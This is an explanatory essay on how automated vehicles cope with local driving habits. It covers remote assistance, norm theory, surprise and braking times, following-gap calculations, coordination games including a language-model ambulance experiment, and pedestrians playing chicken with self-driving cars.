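# Autonomous-vehicle safety reports and the hazards of driving without local norms

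## Automated cars and the unwritten rules of the road

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within set conditions. It steers, brakes and monitors the road, while ordinary driver-assistance features leave the monitoring to the human driver. SAE International, the automotive standards body, ranks automation from Level 0, where the human driver does everything, to Level 5. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a research review, says that the system monitors the surroundings from Level 3 upwards. The robotaxis that now carry passengers with an empty driver's seat are Level 4, which means they can operate without a human driver, but only within set conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, uses the term "rider-only miles" for the miles its cars drive without a human driver, whether or not a passenger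 is aboard.

The set conditions usually include an area, and often weather and types of road. When Tennant, Neels and colleagues published *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (2021), Waymo's driverless taxis ran in one part of Phoenix, Arizona, in good weather. By February 2026 the company had 3,000 vehicles and drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Developers have to show that the system can handle whatever it is likely to meet, and limiting the streets and weather reduces the number of situations they must cover. Even locating the car can be harder in some places than in others. Satellite positioning becomes unreliable beside tall buildings, as Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin noted in *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), and the software must then decide whether to rely on it or on the sensors that track the lane markings. The system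 must also handle local driving habits, although no map shows them.

When a driverless car's software cannot resolve a situation, it can ask a person elsewhere for help, which the industry calls remote assistance. Waymo says that its staff give advice in response to specific requests from the driving system, which can use or reject it, and that nobody watches a given car continuously. About 70 such agents were on duty at any time in February 2026. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped vehicle, as The Star reported in *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla gives its staff more control, and told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that they can take over and drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. The office questioned seven companies, and none would disclose how often its cars need help, as it reported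 in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). It also cited a federal finding that a Waymo car had passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

Remote assistance probably does little for the small negotiations of traffic, because two drivers settle who goes first in a second or two, and a car that has to request help misses its turn. Markey's office objected that half of Waymo's remote staff work overseas and need only a driving licence from where they work, even though the rules of the road vary from place to place. The rules do vary, but no licence exam covers the habits people pick up by driving in a particular town.

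### Law, convention and habit

Traffic law consists of the rules of the road that the state writes down and punishes people for breaking, and it leaves a good deal unsettled. At an American four-way stop, for example, cars go in order of arrival, but Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin ask what counts as arriving when one car stops short of its line and another never quite stops. Drivers resolve such cases with conventions, which are shared ways of deciding who goes first, such as waving, flashing the headlights or edging forward. A local driving norm is a habit that drivers in a place follow and expect of one another, whether or not the law requires it. Local norms therefore include some conventions and some clear violations of the law.

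Tennant and colleagues distinguish what physics permits, what the law says drivers must do, what official guidance says they should do, and what they tend to do. Britain's Highway Code, the government's guide for road users, contains both the legal requirements and the guidance. Only breaking a "must" rule is a criminal offence, though breaking a "should" rule may count against a driver in court. Under Rule 110, drivers may flash their headlights only to show that they are there. In practice, British drivers flash them to invite somebody else to go first, or from close behind to make somebody get out of the way, so the same signal can be a courtesy or a threat. In Italy, flashing headlights serves the same purpose as sounding the horn. In an earlier survey by one of the team, 88% of 8,971 people in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

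In the Pittsburgh left, the first driver waiting to turn left goes as soon as the light turns green, and oncoming drivers let that one car through even though they legally have priority. Krisher (2017), in *What's holding back self-driving cars?*, describes this as a courtesy of southwestern Pennsylvania that people also practice in Boston. The California stop is a slow roll through a stop sign when there is no cross traffic. Near Ann Arbor, Michigan, rush-hour drivers cross a double yellow line to queue for a left turn onto the freeway. Krisher also reports that people routinely exceed the speed limit by 10 to 15 mph.

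Driving norms can differ by type of road, even within one town. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, analysed 321,945 trips by 2,468 drivers in the Ann Arbor area. On highways, drivers with a clear road went well above the posted limit, especially where the limit was low. On local roads, their average speed was very close to the limit. A car that kept to a 45 mph limit on one of those highways would therefore be much slower than the traffic around it, while one that kept to the limit on a local street would barely stand out. Drivers also followed one another more closely on highways, with an average gap of 1.42 seconds, compared with 2.07 seconds on local roads.

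### What drivers expect of one another

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), distinguishes two kinds of belief that keep such habits going. An empirical expectation is a belief that enough people in the relevant group follow a rule. A normative expectation is a belief that enough of them think one ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't. Because a normative expectation is about other people's beliefs, a person can hold it while privately disliking the rule. For two drivers meeting at a junction, the empirical expectation can be simplified to a belief about what the other driver will do, and the normative expectation to a belief about what the other driver ought to do.

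On Bicchieri's account, empirical expectations are enough to sustain a convention. If everyone else drives on the right, nobody gains by driving on the left. A social norm needs both empirical and normative expectations, because people can usually gain something by breaking it. A convention can become a social norm, and Bicchieri uses traffic rules as an example. She observes in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, that a reckless driver injures other people, who therefore come to want everyone to comply and to blame anyone who does not. She also defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm for one group and unknown to another.

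The Pittsburgh left shows how normative and empirical expectations can differ. Imagine that a driver planning to go straight is waiting at a red light, opposite a car signalling left. A visitor to the city believes the other car should wait and assumes that it will. A local may agree that it should wait, but be quite sure that it is about to go. They share a normative expectation but have opposite empirical ones, so when the light changes, the local keeps a foot on the brake and the visitor pulls away. A driving system that predicted other cars' behaviour from the traffic code alone would make the visitor's mistake. Krisher reported that Carnegie Mellon University's researchers addressed this by having their cars wait at least a full second at a green light for the junction to clear. This covers the case where the automated car gives way, but not what it should do when it is the one turning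 left.

In a California stop, a driver rolls through an empty junction to save time, and would do so whatever other drivers did. That makes it closer to a custom than to a norm in Bicchieri's sense. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews essay on her *Norms in the Wild* distinguishes customs from norms in that people following a custom act alike, but each for independent reasons. A custom can still create an empirical expectation, since the driver behind has watched many cars roll through and may count on the next one doing it too.

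### Why the habits are hard to write down

Engineers would like a list of the informal rules that drivers follow. One engineer at a self-driving company asked Tennant and colleagues how to put "all the unwritten rules of the road" into a form that a car could use. He was exasperated that people often work out who was liable only after a crash, and said, "Tell me in advance!" In 2019 researchers and a developer jointly called for a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code" that would settle, for example, when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction or pass a broken traffic light.

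Fieldwork at Nissan suggests why nobody has simply written these rules down. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin, social scientists at the carmaker's research centre in Silicon Valley, filmed city junctions, interviewed people on the spot and travelled with drivers and pedestrians. Their engineering colleagues wanted the results as state-transition diagrams, in which a pedestrian is "waiting" and then, under stated conditions, becomes "crossing". The behaviour they filmed did not fit that format. A man in San Francisco waits at a red light, then crosses early because he is standing in a group and somebody else has gone. Two women step off the kerb, stop, look about and point; the driver who was waiting for them sees that they are together and working out where to go, and drives on. Another woman takes a large step into the road behind a parked car. Software that treats her as a moving object would register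 a potential collision, but a human driver sees that she is walking round to her own driver's door. Interpreting each case correctly depends on knowing who is with whom or what a person is doing, which a record of positions and speeds does not directly contain.

The Nissan group noticed one habit that did translate into software. Drivers at four-way stops "piggyback": if a car crossing the junction blocks the driver whose turn is next, a later arrival with a clear path goes first, and nobody minds. The engineers were eager to program this. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin think that was because the software already tracked the order of arrival and whether a path was clear. Whether a habit gets programmed may depend more on how well it fits the software's existing categories than on how much other drivers rely on it.

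Much of the communication between road users is also two-way. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin recorded a pedestrian who waved a driver on, but the driver waved her across instead. The fieldwork in *On the Road with an Autonomous Passenger Shuttle* recorded drivers agreeing on their next moves through the windscreen with gestures, nods and lip-reading. Nissan's group first imagined a strip of lights that would let the car take part in such exchanges, but this was far beyond what the system could perceive and respond to, so they settled for a strip that showed what the car was about to do. They were not sure even this would help, since drivers communicate largely by how they move. Later work gives some support to the idea that movement matters. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), human drivers felt less stress and hesitated less when an automated car adjusted its movement to theirs than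 when it always yielded or always went first.

The Nissan study is a decade old, and its account of what sensors and software cannot do is out of date. A fleet that drives four million miles a week has evidently overcome much of the perception problem. But riders still complain about the cars' manners. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (Deng et al., 2026), robotaxi users said that the cars do not flash their lights in thanks or sound a short warning on a blind bend. One said that human drivers get ready to move when the brake lights ahead go out, whereas robotaxis tend to wait until the car in front is moving. These impressions are weak evidence about safety by themselves, but a driver behind might well notice that difference in timing.

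Tennant and colleagues object most strongly that no set of rules covers every case it will have to govern, a problem that better perception would not solve. They compare this to industrial disputes in which staff "work to rule", following their contracts to the letter as a protest and so revealing how much of the job depended on unwritten practices. Writing a driving habit into software also makes it rigid and uniform, even if drivers had adapted it to circumstances or it had varied between towns. Some habits do not deserve to be preserved. Tennant and colleagues cite research that found drivers yield less often to pedestrians from some racial groups.

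### When a lawful act is a hazard

A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. A conflict is an encounter in which road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. A crash is the collision itself. For example, an automated car may stop completely at a stop sign, as the law requires, when nothing is crossing. If the driver behind expects it to roll through and is already looking left for a gap, the stop is a hazard. The hazard becomes a conflict if she has to brake to avoid the car, and a crash follows if she looks ahead too late.

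This doesn't make the stop wrong. The driver behind should have left more room, and a court would very likely say so. But a car's behaviour can make a dangerous encounter more likely even when the car is not to blame. Slow driving raises the same problem. According to Government Technology, a police officer once pulled over a Google prototype for going 11 mph below the speed limit, and on the Michigan highways that Huang and colleagues measured, a car could stand out just as much by driving exactly at the limit. Still, following the local habit may be more dangerous than departing from it. A driver who rolls through a stop sign has less time to notice a pedestrian. A car that stops fully removes that hazard but creates another, and reasoning alone will not show which is larger.

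The first questions are whether a lack of local norms causes harm, to whom, and how anyone would know. Since 2021, a federal order has required companies in the United States to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo also has a concept, "Drivership", for how its driving meets other road users' expectations. But the federal order covers crashes, so if a car confuses an oncoming driver and the driver only honks, the company may have nothing to report. How much developers' public reports reveal about such encounters is a separate question.

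## How an unexpected manoeuvre leads to a collision

A driver following another car chooses her speed and gap based on what she expects it to do. If it does something else, she has to notice the change, revise her prediction, and then brake or steer in the space that remains. The cars collide if the space runs out before she has slowed enough. Local habits affect her initial choice of speed and gap because she bases much of her prediction on them.

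### Prediction and surprise

In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström treat surprise as a mismatch between what a road user observes and what that person believed beforehand. One of their measures is surprisal, −log P, where P is the probability that the observer gave to an event. Suppose a driver approaching a yellow light is 95% sure that the car ahead will go through. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal is 0.05 if the car goes and 3.0 if it stops. In a town where half the drivers stop, she would be only 50% sure, and the surprisal of the same stop would be 0.7.

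A strong local habit therefore makes any departure from it more surprising, because drivers who have watched nearly everyone do the same thing confidently expect the next driver to do it too. Surprise also depends on context, since a driver expects the car ahead to brake just before a red light or a visible queue but not on a clear road.

Even the most likely event has a surprisal above zero. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore also use a measure that compares the probability of what happened with that of the most likely outcome, and equals zero when that outcome occurs. They tried this and three other measures on two encounters between human drivers that Waymo cars had recorded. In one, a car stopped abruptly during a right turn and the driver behind had to respond. The two encounters show that the measures can be calculated for real traffic, but provide little evidence of how closely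 the scores match the surprise drivers feel.

### The gap drivers keep

Drivers around Ann Arbor often followed more closely than the average gaps that Huang and colleagues measured there. In the closest 2.5% of their following, drivers were typically only 0.44 seconds behind the car ahead on highways and 0.80 seconds behind on local roads. These gaps are survivable as long as the car ahead doesn't brake hard, which it seldom does. In the same data, only the hardest 2.5% of an average driver's braking exceeded about 2.8 m/s² on highways and 2.6 m/s² on local roads.

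People may follow automated cars even more closely than they follow human drivers. In *Large Car-following Data Based on Lyft level-5 Open Dataset*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used recordings from 20 self-driving cars on a fixed route in Palo Alto, California. They compared 29,449 cases of a human following an automated car with 42,892 cases of a human following another human. The time gap averaged 1.34 seconds behind automated cars and 1.51 seconds behind human drivers, and it varied less behind automated cars. Earlier studies of Waymo data had produced contradictory results, which Li and colleagues attributed to small samples. One of those datasets had only 274 cases of people following an automated car. Their own sample is far larger, but it covers only one company's cars on one route.

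### How long a surprised driver takes to brake

By the standard figures, drivers take roughly twice as long to brake when surprised as when they fully anticipate the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) reports these figures as 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common one, such as brake lights coming on, and 1.5 seconds for a real surprise, such as something suddenly entering the driver's path. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which draws on four coordinated braking studies, gives a lower mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object.

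Markkula and colleagues doubt that any fixed figure for drivers' reaction time is right. They analysed recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving drivers of cars, trucks and buses, most of them in the United States. From the video they worked out how fast the image of the vehicle ahead was growing on the following driver's retina, an effect called looming. Dividing the rate of growth by the size of the image roughly indicates how soon the vehicles will collide if neither changes speed. Drivers usually began to brake less than a second after this measure reached a threshold, and sooner when the situation was more urgent. The researchers conclude that drivers in an emergency respond quickly to looming, but that looming builds up late, so the response looks slow when it is timed from the first brake light.

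These two accounts can be reconciled. A driver who half expects the car ahead to stop can lift her foot off the accelerator as soon as its brake lights come on. A driver who is sure it will keep going may assume that the other driver has only tapped the brakes, and do nothing until the car is visibly getting bigger. She may then respond quickly, but she has already lost part of the gap. Markkula and colleagues studied only crashes and near-crashes, so the recordings can't show how often the first kind of driver avoids trouble altogether.

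Expectation also affects where drivers look. A driver who thinks the car in front has gone, or is about to go, can look at the cross traffic instead. She may then miss both the car's brake lights and the early growth in its apparent size as she approaches it.

Researchers have studied the last stage, the evasive manoeuvre, less. In *Looking for an out*, Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) observe that experiments have concentrated on when drivers respond, and they designed a simulator study of which manoeuvre people choose and how they carry it out. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) tested a computer model of a human driver following a car that brakes hard to a stop. With both cars at 15 m/s and a gap of 1.5 seconds, the simulated driver typically just braked, though in some other runs it swerved without braking.

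### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) with 15 m between them, a gap of one second. The lead car brakes at 4 m/s², harder than drivers normally brake, and would stop after 3.75 seconds and 28 m. The driver behind continues at 15 m/s until she responds, then brakes at 6 m/s².

Suppose she responds after 1.0 second. By then the lead car has slowed to 11 m/s, so she is closing on it at 4 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by ½ × 4 × 1.0² = 2 m, to 13 m. Once she brakes, she loses speed faster than the lead car by 2 m/s², so the gap shrinks by another 4² ÷ (2 × 2) = 4 m before their speeds match. The gap never falls below 9 m.

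Now suppose she takes 1.75 seconds to start braking. By then she is closing at 4 × 1.75 = 7 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by ½ × 4 × 1.75² = 6.1 m, to 8.9 m. She would need 7² ÷ (2 × 2) = 12.25 m to match the lead car's speed, so she hits it about 1.7 seconds after she starts braking, at a closing speed of √(7² − 2 × 2 × 8.875) = √13.5, or about 3.7 m/s (8 mph).

| Time since the lead car braked | Lead car's speed | Follower who responds after 1.0 s | Follower who responds after 1.75 s |
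|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15 m/s | 15 m/s, gap 15 m | 15 m/s, gap 15 m |
| 1 s | 11 m/s | 15 m/s, gap 13 m | 15 m/s, gap 13 m |
| 2 s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s, gap 10 m | 13.5 m/s, gap 7.2 m |
| 3 s | 3 m/s | 3 m/s, gap 9 m | 7.5 m/s, gap 1.7 m |
| 3.4 s | 1.3 m/s | 0.5 m/s, gap 9.2 m | 5.0 m/s, contact |

She must start braking within about 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision. Her front bumper is 15 + 28.1 = 43.1 m from where the lead car's rear bumper will stop, and she needs 18.75 m of that for braking. That leaves 24.4 m she can travel before she brakes, which takes 1.6 seconds at 15 m/s.

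A response of 1.75 seconds is slow even by the standard figures for a real surprise, and it fits a driver who was looking elsewhere better than one who was watching the car ahead. But small differences in the gap can also decide whether the cars collide. With another 1.9 m, the slower driver would have avoided the collision. The 0.17-second difference that Li and colleagues found between following a human and following an automated car is 2.6 m at this speed.

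### Where each departure from habit acts

The lead car in the example could be stopping late for a yellow light. It starts to brake 28 m from the stop line, and at 15 m/s it would have crossed the line in under two seconds, perhaps before the light turned red. If local drivers would keep going, the follower expects to go through behind it and may even be speeding up. She doesn't expect the lead car to stop, and because it brakes late, it also has to brake hard. A car that began to brake twice as far from the line would need to decelerate at only 2 m/s².

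Automated cars may not brake this hard very often. Wang, Farah and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Behavioral Differences of Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles at Signalized Intersections*, suggest that automated cars brake much harder than people when a light suddenly turns yellow. However, they measured Waymo cars approaching red lights and queues, where the cars braked more gently than human drivers did.

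An autonomous car that hesitates at a gap locals would take is barely moving or has not moved at all. The driver behind expects it to go, looks for her own gap in the cross traffic, and pulls forward. She has very little room for error. When Wang and colleagues measured queues at traffic lights, human drivers had stopped on average 1.73 m behind Waymo cars, compared with 2.77 m behind other human drivers. At the average acceleration they recorded for people leaving a stop line, 1.23 m/s², a driver who didn't look ahead would cover 1.73 m in 1.7 seconds and 2.77 m in 2.1 seconds. The impact after 1.73 m would be slight, at a little over 2 m/s.

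Measurements of more than one system show slow starts like this. In the queues, Waymo cars began to move 1.82 seconds after the vehicle ahead, while human drivers behind another human took 1.04 seconds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in 120 runs behind another vehicle. The system took 1.9 to 2.9 seconds to start moving and cruised with a median gap of 8.5 seconds. It passed because it never hit the vehicle ahead. This kind of test has no following driver, so it could not detect a problem the slow starts might cause behind the car.

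At a stop sign, the driver behind expects the car ahead to slow down, but not to stop completely. By the time it does, she may be watching the cross traffic, so a full stop leads to a collision mainly because she isn't looking ahead, and the collision happens at low speed. Right turns are similar, and *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* links yielding on a right turn with crashes into a stopped lead vehicle.

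A car that keeps to the speed limit in faster traffic makes no sudden movement. Drivers going 10 to 15 mph faster close on it at 4.5 to 6.7 m/s, and one who first sees it from 100 m away has at least 15 seconds to slow down or change lanes. But the car's apparent size grows slowly at that distance, so the driver may take some time to realise how slow it is. If a vehicle between them has been hiding the slow car and then moves out of the lane, the driver loses most of those seconds. Keeping to the limit shortens the gap behind the car because faster vehicles keep catching up with it, and each has to make room.

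### Fault and causal contribution

In a front-to-rear crash, the striking vehicle hits the struck vehicle from behind. The law usually blames the driver of the striking vehicle. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers should leave enough space to stop safely if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, and American states generally forbid following more closely than is reasonable and prudent. The rule makes sense because the driver in front may have to stop for a child, and only the driver behind controls the gap. Courts in many American states presume that the rear driver was negligent, but she can rebut this, for instance by showing that the car in front stopped abruptly for no good reason.

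Whether the lead car contributed to the crash depends on what would have happened if it had behaved differently. In the worked example, the slower follower doesn't hit the lead car if it brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4, because the gap then never falls below 5.8 m. She might respond a little later to gentler braking, but she could take up to 2.2 seconds and still avoid a collision. She also avoids one if the lead car drives on through the yellow light. She could have prevented the crash herself by leaving a longer gap or responding sooner. The lead car's braking, her following distance and her response time were all causes of the crash, and the law holds her responsible for those within her control.

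Huang and colleagues wrote that driverless cars "may be partially responsible" for crashes that are largely the other driver's responsibility. The word "responsible" doesn't distinguish between being at fault and helping to cause the crash. Even if a court decides every case correctly, its rulings won't show how many extra crashes an automated car causes without being at fault.

Research on red-light cameras shows how unexpected stops can lead to collisions between human drivers. The cameras lead more drivers to stop, as the law already required. Hu and Cicchino (2025), in *Impact of automatic emergency braking on the benefits of red-light safety cameras*, pooled 35 earlier studies and found that the cameras were associated with a 21% increase in rear-end crashes and a 10% increase in those causing injury. According to *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety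 cameras* (2025), a summary from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the extra crashes happen when drivers stop suddenly to avoid a fine. The striking driver was presumably to blame in most of these crashes, but many would not have happened without the camera.

According to the same studies, the extra crashes don't justify running the light. Total injury crashes fell by 19%, because the cameras prevent side impacts, which are much more dangerous. A developer deciding how its cars should treat a yellow light faces a similar choice, and can't make it just by working out who would be at fault.

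Other people can also help prevent these collisions without changing the manoeuvre itself. Hu and Cicchino estimated that the increase in rear-end crashes would shrink from 21% to 13.5% if every vehicle had automatic emergency braking, which shortens the following car's response time. In its own study of red-light cameras, the U.S. Department of Transportation suggested warning drivers that the vehicle ahead might stop suddenly for a red light. This would change what the following driver expects.

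### When cautious driving is easier to predict

Many of the differences between automated and human driving should help the driver behind. Wang and colleagues found that Waymo cars began slowing further from the junction than human drivers did. The cars' hardest braking averaged 1.82 m/s² when approaching a red light, against 2.09 m/s² for human drivers, and 1.59 m/s² when approaching a queue, against 1.84 m/s². Gentler braking gives the driver behind longer to respond, as the worked example shows. Wang and colleagues add that this driver may not expect the car to slow so early, but a surprise that leaves plenty of room is much less dangerous than a late one.

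In *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, Lu, Tan and Zhang used Waymo recordings and found that people drove more steadily behind an automated car, mainly because its speed fluctuated less. They found no change in their measures of following safety.

People can also learn how a consistent car behaves. A driver who knows that robotaxis always stop at yellow lights will not be surprised when one does, even if everyone else in town drives through. But she has to recognise the car first. In a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, reviewed by Wang and colleagues, human drivers behaved differently around an automated car only when they could tell it apart from an ordinary one.

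Drivers may cancel some of this benefit by leaving less room when they cut in. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.58 m for the Waymo cars and 9.57 m for the human-driven vehicles, and most of the difference remained at similar speeds. They suggest that drivers may exploit a car they know will give way, or that its reliable braking may make a smaller gap feel safe.

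It is unclear how much danger this adds. Gaps under 5 m were less common in front of the Waymo cars (9.1% of cases against 14.4%). In 91% of the cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car, the other driver was going at least as fast, so the gap was not closing at that moment. Alhuraish and colleagues take these drivers' higher speed as a sign of exploitation, but a faster car also pulls away after merging.

People do not always adapt, either. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a driving-simulator study, reports that the time drivers spent following at short gaps fell from 28.5% to 18.1% as the share of automated trucks rose. This was because drivers were behind trucks more often and kept longer gaps there, not because they had changed how they followed.

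## What happens when two drivers follow different conventions

Two attentive, skilled drivers can still come into conflict when each follows a sensible rule about who goes first and the rules don't match. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, calls this miscoordination, meaning that the parties want the same outcome but fail to reach it.

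Real drivers would each rather go first, so they don't want exactly the same outcome. Hammond and colleagues still treat two drivers on the same road as having nearly the same aim, because both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting ahead.

### A left turn as a coordination game

Suppose a light turns green for a car waiting to turn left and an oncoming car waiting to go straight. Each driver can go or wait. The table gives illustrative penalties in seconds, with the left-turner's first. The 100-second penalty for a conflict represents hard braking, fright and the chance of a crash.

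| | Oncoming car goes | Oncoming car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Left-turner goes** | −100, −100 (conflict) | 0, −3 (the Pittsburgh left) |
| **Left-turner waits** | −3, 0 (the legal order) | −5, −5 (both lose time) |

If one car goes and the other waits, neither driver could do better by changing only her own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, and this game has two. Either the one set by law or the one set by the Pittsburgh habit works if both drivers expect it.

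Each driver's best choice depends on p, the probability that the other will go. On average, she loses 100p seconds if she goes and 3p + 5(1 − p) seconds if she waits. Going is better only if p is below 5/102, or about 5%, so she should go only if she is almost certain that the other driver will wait. A Pittsburgh driver turning left and a visitor going straight can both be that certain. Both then go, which is the right choice given what each believes, and they get the worst result in the table. Better car control would help them only after they had both set off.

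Hammond and colleagues contrast coordination games with two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In the latter, a designer can find a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. A coordination game can have many good but incompatible solutions, so a car that drives well alone, or among copies of itself, may do badly among Pittsburgh drivers.

### From conflicts to crashes

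If 30% of left-turning drivers in a city expect to go first and the rest wait, an oncoming automated car that always proceeds on green will have 300 conflicts in 1,000 encounters. If the oncoming drivers were all locals who let the first left-turning car through, there would be no conflicts.

A conflict becomes a crash only if neither driver evades it. Suppose the automated car fails to evade in 5% of conflicts and the human driver in 10%. If these failures are independent, both fail in 0.5% of conflicts, which gives 1.5 crashes in 300 conflicts. But the failures may well not be independent. A wet road or a blocked view hampers both drivers, and both may brake late because each predicts that the other will give way. If the human failed in half of the conflicts in which the car failed, there would be 7.5 crashes.

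| Conflicts in which the automated car fails to evade | Share of those in which the human also fails | Crashes per 300 conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 50% | 7.5 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 50% | 0.75 |

Making the car ten times better at evading collisions would cut crashes to a tenth, but all 300 conflicts would still happen. Each time, someone would have to brake or swerve, and the drivers behind might have to as well.

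The developer could instead change who goes first. At p = 0.3, the automated car loses an average of 30 seconds by going and 4.4 by waiting, so it should wait, even though the wait will usually be unnecessary. The one-second pause that Carnegie Mellon's researchers gave their cars is a quick way to do this. It adds less than 17 minutes of delay over 1,000 encounters and prevents most of the 300 conflicts if the drivers who want to turn first set off within that second. In a city where nobody turns first, the pause would only add delay and perhaps surprise the driver behind.

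### Two language models and an ambulance

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with language models driving simulated cars. They fine-tuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training each further on a narrow set of examples. One copy learned US rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The examples were questions and answers about yielding, emergency lanes and other manoeuvres, which GPT-4 generated and the researchers reviewed by hand.

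In each run, an ambulance approached the two cars from behind on a two-lane road. Another model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in text, and each driving model responded with an action such as "move to right lane" or "maintain speed". The models had no earlier encounters to learn from. A run counted as a failure if the cars' moves blocked the ambulance. The US and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

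That difference is much too large to be chance, but the experiment was set up to produce it. If one car pulls right and the other left on a two-lane road, they block both lanes. If both models had followed their training perfectly, the ambulance would have got stuck almost every time, so the nine successful runs are harder to explain than the 31 failures. Drivers trained on US and Indian rules also rarely meet, because the two countries drive on opposite sides. The Pittsburgh left is a more realistic case, since drivers with incompatible expectations meet at the same junction.

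Testing two models that had both learned the US rules would also have helped. The untuned models shared the same defaults, so they were likely to choose alike. Without that test, it is hard to tell how many failures came from the conflicting rules and how many from fine-tuning that made the models worse at the task in general.

GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the experiment involved no real car. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may not reflect driving with complex sensors and continuous control. A driver who sees the next car drifting left can change her mind within a second or so, whereas these models chose from discrete moves. The experiment illustrates that two drivers can each follow a valid rule and fail together, but the payoff table already shows this. The experiment doesn't estimate how often this happens on real roads.

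*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) found a smaller difference in an experiment with human drivers. About 1% of merges between two people ended in a collision (3 collisions), compared with 3% of merges between a person and an automated vehicle (11 collisions). The difference was not statistically significant. But people spent more time looking at the automated vehicle and more often felt unsafe afterwards. They may have avoided some collisions by paying closer attention, which a driver in busy traffic can't always do.

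Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decline as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting one another, though it may persist when they must decide in a split second. If both sides want the same thing, one can announce what it will do and the other can follow. Waymo (2024) says its cars display icons on the roof to tell pedestrians when the car is yielding.

### The game of chicken at a crosswalk

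A car that is known to always yield solves the coordination problem but gives everyone else no reason to wait. In the payoff table, p is then zero, so going first carries no risk. Adam Millard-Ball, an urban planning scholar, applied this reasoning to pedestrians in a paper that Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* summarises. He describes crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both lose badly if neither does. The pedestrian has more to lose, but whether she backs down also depends on local habits. Where pedestrians normally wait, drivers are less likely to yield to one who doesn't, so stepping out is more dangerous.

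If every car reliably avoids hitting people, pedestrians no longer need to know the local habits. Millard-Ball outlines three possible results. Pedestrians might take over city centres and slow cars almost to a halt, so that passengers get out at the edge and walk. Governments might respond with fences, fines and rules that hold pedestrians liable. Or people might keep driving themselves, because pedestrians would still be wary of human drivers. He made these forecasts from a model before robotaxis were common.

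The model also implies that a pedestrian needs to be extremely sure the car will stop, so a reputation for usually stopping would not be enough. If she counts being hit as a loss of a million seconds instead of 100, the calculation that gave drivers a threshold of 5% gives her a threshold of about five in a million.

A robot that stops for everyone may never get anywhere, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem". One proposed remedy is to leave people slightly unsure whether the vehicle will stop. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a model in which a vehicle and a pedestrian approach each other in steps and choose at each step whether to go fast or slow. Both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to. The small remaining chance that the vehicle will keep going gives the pedestrian a reason to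 wait. Soni and Fox suggest that the vehicle coming uncomfortably close could serve as the threat instead of a collision, since people dislike that too.

In one experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s and slowed the pedestrians by making them put one foot in every floor tile. When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. Pedestrians rarely yielded 4 m from the meeting point but nearly always yielded before reaching it, much as the model predicts.

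The model fitted best if pedestrians treated a collision as no worse than a three-second delay. This can't be how people value being hit by a car. The vehicle was too slow to do much harm, and the participants knew that an operator on board would stop it if they were in danger. The operator made three emergency stops, and the pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. Three incidents are very little evidence, but these pedestrians behaved as Millard-Ball predicts people will when they are sure that the vehicle will stop.

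### Do people take advantage of automated cars?

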